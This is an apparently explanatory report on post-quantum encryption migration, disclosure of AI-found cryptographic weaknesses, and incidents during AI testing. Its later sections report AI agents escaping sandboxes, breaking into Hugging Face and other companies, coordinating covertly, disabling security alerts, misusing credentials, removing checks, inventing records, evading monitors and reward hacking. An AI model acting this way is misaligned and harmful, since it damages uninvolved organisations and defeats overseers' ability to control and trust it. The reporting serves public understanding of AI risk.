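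OMB issued its memo two days after the order, asking agencies for migration plans by 22 October and setting 2035 as the target for their remaining systems. GSA (2026), the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, reports that a working group on staff identity and access first met in August, with 40 people from 17 agencies. But official guidance on what a cryptographic inventory should contain isn't due until March 2027, five months after the deadline for the plans that depend on those inventories.

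Other governments have chosen similar dates.

| | First step | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Plans by October 2026 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Initial planning by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | National plans under way by end of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, where feasible |
| Google and Microsoft | | | 2029 |
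| Cloudflare | | | 2027 |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre kept its dates for the post-quantum transition after Anthropic's work on lattices, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports. The EU's dates come from a roadmap that its member states agreed in June 2025.

France is pressing suppliers to adopt post-quantum encryption. From 2027 its cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products that lack it, and by 2030 buyers of some security products will have to insist on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. About 90 products and services currently have the agency's approval. A spokesperson called 2027 a milestone rather than a deadline, meant to ensure that buyers have products to choose from in 2030.

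Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare set 2029 as their target, but on 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its own to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Large technology companies can move faster partly because they write much of their own software, whereas a hospital has to wait for dozens of suppliers. Google also makes the most widely used browser, so it controls both ends of many connections.

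In October NIST also finalised the timetable that Gidney had supported in draft. Between 2030 and 2035, an organisation may keep using the old public-key methods if it assesses and accepts the risk, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). These deadlines would all be too late if the machine arrived in 2029, and even a machine that arrived in 2036 could expose messages that organisations sent before they switched.

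### How far the migration has got

The best figures are for web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) announced in late October 2025 that more than half of the traffic people sent through its network used post-quantum key exchange. Tom's Hardware reports that the share of browser connections had reached 73% by December 2026. Most of these users did nothing to get this protection, because browser makers and Cloudflare switched it on for them.

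After a browser connects to Cloudflare, Cloudflare often has to open a second connection to fetch the page from the website owner's server, called the origin. Only 18% of origin servers support the new key exchange.

GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against comparing the two percentages directly. The first counts requests, so a popular website has a large effect on it, while the second counts servers, so a tiny website's server matters as much as a bank's. Cloudflare (2026) also tests whether a server can use the new method, not whether it prefers it. Multiplying 73% by 18% therefore doesn't give the share of traffic that is protected all the way.

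Progress on certificates is much slower. DigiCert, which sells them, found in its 2026 survey that 87% of organisations were planning, testing or carrying out post-quantum projects, but only 7% had put post-quantum or hybrid encryption into most of their certificates, up two percentage points from a year earlier (SecurityWorldMarket's *Survey finds PQC preparation is stalling* (2026)). At that pace the rest would take more than 40 years, although adoption should speed up when certificate issuers and browsers change their defaults.

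The GAO's audit of 24 large federal agencies is the most detailed look at inventories. Only one agency had a complete list of its priority systems with vulnerable encryption, 22 had incomplete lists, and one had no list, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. None of the 24 had tested post-quantum encryption on its own systems.

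The auditors published these findings in October 2026 but collected their evidence between February 2024 and September 2025, before the June order gave agencies firm dates and named people in charge. The findings show how little agencies did while 2035 was the main target, but they are a poor guide to what agencies have done since.

### Is this another Y2K?

The move to post-quantum encryption is usually compared to Y2K, the effort to fix computer programs that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. That work also began with inventories and involved old systems that few people understood. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on it. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated, as they could after a successful move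 to post-quantum encryption.

Y2K was easier to plan for than a code-breaking quantum computer because everyone knew the date. An engineer could also set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke. Most failures would have been noticeable, so someone could have fixed them afterwards. A government with a secret code-breaking computer would try to keep its victims from noticing, and fixing the encryption later would not protect the secrets that the government had already read.

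The cost is uncertain. The US government estimates that moving priority federal systems to the new methods would cost about $7.1 billion, according to *GAO*, a MeriTalk article on the audit. The estimate draws on assessments from 21 agencies, all of which admitted that their figures weren't fully accurate. Three other agencies had made no assessment. Much of the money would go to replacing old systems that can't run the new methods, and agencies would eventually have had to replace many of those systems anyway. The June order sets deadlines but provides no money.

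If Recht is right and nobody ever builds a code-breaking quantum computer, much of this spending will have been unnecessary. Some will still be useful, because someone could find a way to break RSA or elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. In December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration because of discoveries by AI companies, not a new quantum computer. An organisation with a good inventory and flexible software can respond to either threat.

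### Sellers and "quantum signalling"

Many of the people who warn about the quantum threat also sell protection from it. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to government agencies, published its explanation of OMB's memo three days after the memo came out. QuSecure's *Executing OMB’s M-26-15 Core Objectives With QuProtect* matches each of the memo's aims to a feature of the company's product. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures* describes the NSA's December warning and tells organisations to contact KXCO, which has a product for each kind of signed document. IBM sells both quantum computers and help in defending against them.

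The warnings may still be true, since NIST, the GAO and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre give similar advice and have nothing to sell. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims about how urgently a particular customer needs a particular product.

Gregory Carpenter of the cybersecurity consultancy CW-Pensec told Infosecurity Magazine that several large organisations do more "quantum signalling" than real work. DigiCert's figures fit this complaint, since 87% of organisations say they are doing something but only 7% have changed most of their certificates. Cloudflare's figures for key exchange don't fit it, because they measure actual connections rather than what organisations say they are doing.

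Buyers can find out which suppliers are signalling by asking for details. The American and Australian agencies suggest asking whether a supplier has an inventory of its own encryption, whether any of it is fixed in hardware, and whether its post-quantum version is ready for everyday use. Few buyers ask so far. Carpenter says even banks, which are further ahead than most, don't yet require post-quantum encryption from their suppliers. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI, a security company, says suppliers put the work off when customers don't request it.

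### Preparing without slowing the builders

The contractor rule and the French policy are attempts to end this waiting. They put pressure on companies that sell software and equipment but place no requirements on companies that build quantum computers. OMB's memo can therefore call for the United States to lead in quantum computing and prepare for its dangers without having to trade one goal against the other.

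Organisations changing their encryption also have better incentives than the AI companies in Gan's model, because the change mostly protects their own secrets. News of a better quantum computer gives them a reason to make the change faster.

Some of the benefit still depends on whether others switch too. A ministry that has switched remains exposed when it writes to a law firm that hasn't, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. This is a good reason to set common deadlines, but not to delay quantum research.

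Preparing for a quantum computer doesn't take many specialists away from building one. Eighteen of the 24 agencies in the GAO's audit reported a shortage of cryptography expertise, but they need people who can find and replace encryption in old software, not quantum physicists.

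## Who should be told of a discovery that weakens encryption?

Someone who finds a flaw in a software product usually warns the maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This routine suits encryption badly, because many organisations use the same encryption method and may need years to replace it. In 2026 Google and Anthropic both had to adapt the routine, and Anthropic's attempt set off two weeks of false rumours.

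### Google publishes the cost and keeps the method

In March Google and its co-authors announced how small a quantum computer could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. They withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that the machine would run. Google's researchers had previously published such details in full, including those of their attacks on RSA. Babbush and colleagues now argue that a detailed design could help an attacker. But they think it would be a mistake to also hide how large a computer the attack needs, because people who believe an attack is far off will delay replacing their encryption.

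Embargoes on software flaws usually last a few months. They are often longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards, and the team puts elliptic-curve encryption in that group.

Claims without evidence are also a risk, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and a false announcement could damage them without any quantum computer. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A locksmith could do something similar by opening locks behind a curtain. If customers choose the locks and every one comes back open, they learn that the locksmith can open them but not how.

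Google's proof replaces the customers with a computer program.

1. The team wrote a public program that tests a circuit on 9,000 inputs. It checks whether the circuit correctly performs point addition, the operation that accounts for most of the attack's cost.
2. The team published a fingerprint of its secret circuit. Any change to the circuit would change the fingerprint, so nobody can swap in a different one later.
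3. The program generates its test inputs from the circuit itself, which stops the team from choosing only inputs that the circuit gets right.
4. Special software ran the program on the secret circuit and produced a proof that the circuit had passed. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would have less than a one in 10^39 chance of passing 9,000 random tests. A circuit that failed on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so a dishonest team could keep making small changes until one version passed. That wouldn't matter much, because the attack still works if the circuit is occasionally wrong.

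The proof covers only the circuit's size and accuracy. The estimates of physical qubits and running time also depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and readers have to judge those assumptions without a proof.

### How long the secret lasted

Withholding Google's circuits kept such a design from the public for about three months, until the comparable design that Żarski and colleagues describe came out in June. That is about a twentieth of the 57 months between Google's announcement and the end of 2030, the deadline for US agencies to protect the key exchange in their most important systems.

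The announcement itself may have sped up the rediscovery, because researchers who know that a circuit of a certain size exists have reason to look for one. The early rediscovery did no immediate harm, since no current machine can run either design. A three-month delay would be more valuable if the attack worked on ordinary computers and defenders could install a fix in that time.

Anthropic had an easier case that summer. One of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack on HAWK, a signature method competing to become a NIST standard. Anthropic knew exactly whom to tell, and it informed HAWK's designers in June. It later released its results alongside an announcement on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July. The method had survived two rounds of evaluation but wasn't yet a standard, so there was no large group of users to protect.

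### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next discovery concerned the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. On 15 November an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft paper in the Slack channel of about 20 cryptographers who would soon meet at MIT, according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*. The employee apologised for missing the workshop and asked the group to share the paper only with close collaborators.

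People at the workshop then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). IT之家's *松口气：21 位顶尖专家评估 Anthropic 量子加密研究* (2026) reports that the group's 21 members want to assess discoveries like this one and advise on how to disclose them, and that they describe CIRG as independent of Anthropic. CIRG dates Anthropic's disclosure to 16 November. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG published its assessment the same day.

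Unreleased Claude models found the results in four papers. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The other three support the security of lattice encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

The new algorithm beats earlier ones only on problems far larger than anyone uses. In a hypothetical example, an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, while the new attack takes 2^((log₂ n)³) steps.

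| Size of problem | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^512 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,728 steps |

The new attack is hopeless at size 256 and far better at size 4,096, but it is far from practical at either size. Computer scientists call this kind of growth in running time quasi-polynomial. They call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms others only at extremely large sizes. The draft's title used both words.

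According to CIRG's assessment in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, wouldn't be nearly enough to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, Google's attack on elliptic curves needs about 2^26 hard operations.

The design of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also limits the new method's advantage. Both use structured lattices, which are made of blocks with a regular internal pattern that makes encryption more efficient. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each block, but both standards keep that size at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks.

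### Why the reviewers still say to switch

An organisation that stopped migrating because of the lattice paper would stay on RSA or elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG therefore advises everyone to continue migrating. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support.

Despite that advice, the discovery still matters. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic called it "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will make real systems much easier to break. Separately, recent attacks that run on ordinary computers have made slight theoretical gains against structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis,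 a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

Some cryptographers were already uneasy about structured lattices. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises a well-known 2012 security proof for assuming that problems on ideal lattices, an especially regular kind, are hard to solve. It argues that known attacks have already weakened ideal lattices too much for anyone to rely on them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a less regular kind, so the criticism doesn't apply to them directly.

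Many of CIRG's members specialise in lattices. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which helped develop both standards. These specialists are best able to judge the attack, but they also had reasons to hope it would fail. They nevertheless recommend that NIST standardise methods based on other kinds of mathematics, even if those are less efficient.

CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. Knowing which attacks failed helps people choose an encryption method. Anthropic said, for instance, that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which is a reason to trust them a little more.

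### Two weeks of rumours

While the cryptographers were checking the draft, people outside the group heard that something was coming. On 24 November Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of an AI company finding a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He didn't know how much to believe, and later crossed out the comment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that on 28 November an app developer posted that a company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people".

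The next day an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's new website, which contained little except a promise of a "forthcoming statement". On the morning of 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the RSA claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The papers that came out that evening had nothing to do with RSA.

Even the paper's title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted the title's fingerprint, like the one Google published for its circuit. Nobody can work out a title from its fingerprint alone, but people can guess likely titles and check each for a match, and by the next morning someone had found it. Google's secret circuit is far too complicated to guess this way.

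Many security specialists were angry. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, said that people had lost sleep and spent money on consultants and contingency plans. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the AI companies' silence "a clown show". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had seen a draft and reassured cryptocurrency owners. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why that had been left to "random folks like me".

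The delay had some merit because it gave specialists two weeks to look for mistakes and check whether the attack could affect real systems, which would have been harder in public. Thezvi adds that people who blame Anthropic for keeping quiet are partly blaming it for what others wrote.

But an embargo is meant to give defenders time to fix something, and here there was nothing to fix. Anthropic could have announced in mid-November that it had a theoretical result that didn't affect RSA or threaten any system in use. That announcement would not have helped any attacker. Google did something similar in March, when its paper listed the parts of Bitcoin that a quantum computer would not threaten.

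### What governments know and haven't published

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US government issued a more serious warning. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't identify the affected cryptography. The NSA issued separate advice the same day.

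The agencies may not have meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* links the two, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, said the connection wasn't clear. They pointed out that the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA still requires the highest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. That requirement would be strange if the new discovery had undermined those algorithms.

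Britain's NCSC had already said that the lattice attack was no real threat. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times report that this discovery was different from the published one. The two discoveries are therefore very probably separate.

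| | Published on 30 November | Mentioned by the agencies on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Financial Times |
| What it affects | Structured lattices, in theory | Some encryption in use, not publicly identified |
| Needs a quantum computer? | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not public |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Governments and the few companies they have briefed |

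Several cryptographers who have tried to work out what is affected suspect P-256, an elliptic curve that websites use to prove their identity. Bitcoin uses a different curve. The NSA told operators of sensitive systems to remove several widely used methods, but this list is weak evidence of what is affected, because the NSA had never said that the methods were broken and none of them was approved for those systems anyway.

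Browser makers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On 4 December Google announced that from mid-March the Chrome browser would show a full-page warning when a website's certificate relies on P-256. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from the curve but says it has no inside information. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Kobeissi said that neither announcement suggests that anyone can break P-256 in practice today.

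The Financial Times also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this kind of research, except in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. That would limit how many people know about a dangerous discovery. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a weakness that stays secret. Outsiders can't see how it weighs those two jobs, which is a reason to tell independent cryptographers and allied governments too.

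If an AI model found the weakness, keeping it secret also means protecting the model, because someone who stole the model might be able to make it find the same weakness again. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, told CBS News in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that AI companies need to secure their models like national security assets.

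### Why officials reassured people and told them to hurry

The joint statement said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. But the NSA's own advice called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to speed up at once. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* took the difference as a disagreement inside the government.

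Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the statements were "answering different questions". One is whether an attacker can read well-protected messages today, and the other is whether someone who copies them today will be able to read them later. Mosca's inequality applies to the second question if *z* is the number of years until anyone can break the encryption by any means, not only with a quantum computer. A discovery that makes *z* smaller can be urgent for a ministry that must keep secrets for 20 years, even if it puts no bank accounts at immediate risk.

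The statements also had different audiences. The NSA addressed people who buy military and intelligence equipment, some of which will last for decades and can't be updated. From 1 January 2027, new purchases of this equipment must use quantum-resistant methods. The joint statement was for everyone, including people who had just read that RSA was broken.

Both statements left out the information people most wanted. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the government's advice. James Lyne, the chief executive of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, blamed the AI companies for letting the RSA rumours spread, but told CNN that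 the private disclosure to governments was how the process should work.

The June rediscovery of Google's circuits suggests that such secrets may not last long. The agencies expect criminals and hostile countries to get AI systems with similar abilities. The value of an embargo therefore depends on what defenders can finish before somebody else makes the same discovery.

### A plan for one threat meets another

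Governments planned the move to post-quantum encryption to defend against a future quantum computer. By December they were using it to respond to discoveries made by AI. Much of the work, such as the inventories, carries over. Whitehouse said the discovery was unexpected but "broadly speaking in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating".

The choice of a particular algorithm carries over less well. Anthropic's papers slightly reduced confidence in the new methods, while the unpublished discovery reduced confidence in at least one old method. An organisation that had moved everything to ML-KEM and done nothing more would have been protected against weaknesses in the old methods but more exposed to weaknesses in the new ones.

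In the usual hybrid, the elliptic curve stops being a backup for ML-KEM once a large quantum computer exists. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematical foundations. One candidate is HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. NIST selected it for standardisation in 2025. Running two post-quantum methods takes more resources, so this makes most sense for information that must stay secret for a long time.

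Cryptographic agility helps against both kinds of surprise. The NSA tells buyers to leave enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that readiness depends on "how quickly their organization can respond when those recommendations change".

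Many website owners were waiting for post-quantum certificates so that they would only have to switch once. Under Chrome's new policy, those using P-256 may now have to switch to another conventional method by March and to a post-quantum one later. The NSA similarly suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems that can't yet be upgraded.

The ability to change encryption methods quickly helps only if a trustworthy replacement exists and somebody tells users to switch, but whoever tells them doesn't have to reveal the weakness. For example, a website owner who can reissue certificates automatically can meet Chrome's deadline without knowing what the AI companies found.

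## What goes wrong when AI systems are used before their risks are known?

A developer has to run a new AI model to find out what it can do, and in 2026 several models caused damage while their developers were still finding out. By contrast, cryptographers could check Anthropic's lattice attack on paper years before anyone could build a machine to run it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes between research, use inside the company and use by outsiders. An unknown risk can cause harm at any of these points. Public release exposes the most people, but a released model usually has safeguards that its developer leaves off during testing. Most incidents companies reported in 2026 happened in tests.

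### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions with little human direction. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could see the most they could do. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

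Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used previously unknown flaws to escape the sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

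The trouble had started in training on 12 May, when an agent left a note in an internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board to swap discoveries and divide up the work. Some declined to take part, writing in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission.

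OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had already rewarded some elaborate cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer because they expected the scoring system to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

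One OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were responsible and disclosed this the next day.

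OpenAI then locked the research model away and paused some training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had these protections for its customers but hadn't applied them to its own experiments.

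### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and a government institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

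An outside company, Irregular, built the tests that produced all four cases. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public website. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
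- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later restarted the run from earlier points and found that the model usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

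In July Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been misled about where they were. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same signs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real.

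Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The open connection gave Mythos 5 the opportunity, but a better-aligned model would have stopped. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. CTV News quotes Meta's statement that a configuration error by Irregular had let a model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* names the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*.

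That summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the agents ran on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and tried to get a person to approve malicious code for a live website. The attempts failed. AISI paused its riskiest tests, added live monitoring and tighter internet controls, and resumed most testing around the start of October.

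Skipping these tests would have avoided the incidents, but the first customers would then have received models whose hacking ability nobody had measured.

### Trouble in everyday use inside a company

Companies have published less about what goes wrong when their own staff use a model. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security notifications too and switched them off.

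OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures in its models. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, or invented records without telling the user. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It adds that OpenAI said this the day before revealing its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

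These cases did little damage. But an agent inside an AI company may work on that company's security or its next model, and outsiders learn of the agent's mistakes only if the company notices them and chooses to disclose them.

### How much can tests and monitors reveal?

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and in which some signs suggested a simulation while others suggested that it was real.

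Monitoring may still catch a problem that tests miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often have one model monitor another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

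*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can do this much without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to check. The article also reports that recent models are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

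AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

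Monitors that also read a model's reasoning can still fail. When Anthropic ran some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 case, they missed it because the model's written argument that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion.

Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 often considered that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that more capable models recognise artificial tests more easily, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem realistic to the next.

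Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the worry that a model will behave well only while it suspects a test.

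What the models thought the test was for mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did.

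Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real situations only approximately, and other kinds of bad behaviour could show the reverse pattern. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is.

### What the cheating rates measure

Cheating also distorts test results, because a model that finds an answer key looks more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests.

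The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of reward hacking on 1 December. It measures how often AI agents exploit a weakness in a task's goal or scoring instead of doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

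Developers working to similar deadlines have therefore produced very different results, which suggests they can reduce cheating without leaving the race. But the figures depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and the next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, had a 39% chance, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model it ranked must have scored at least 39%, although OpenAI has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list.

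A low cheating rate is also weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways. Gray Swan measures how often attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan does private work for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself. The poor result for Nvidia's model is some evidence that Gray Swan is independent.

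### The case for releasing early

Some problems appear only when many people use a model. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching this. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, the behavior would occur about 100 times daily, and somebody would probably notice. Customers also create situations that no tester thought of.

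Early release also lets society adapt gradually. If models improve a little at a time, schools can change their exams, security teams can learn from weaker attacks, and legislators can respond to problems they have seen. A developer that worked in private for years and then released a far stronger system would give everyone much less time to adapt. thezvi warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities that nobody considered in advance, which makes it harder to prepare by planning alone.

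After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company could solve AI safety in secret and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The argument works well for harms that people can see and correct. A company can fix a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, and nobody can undo an epidemic. People also need time to adjust between releases. Much of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to take part, as Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's test.

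### Letting a few people in first

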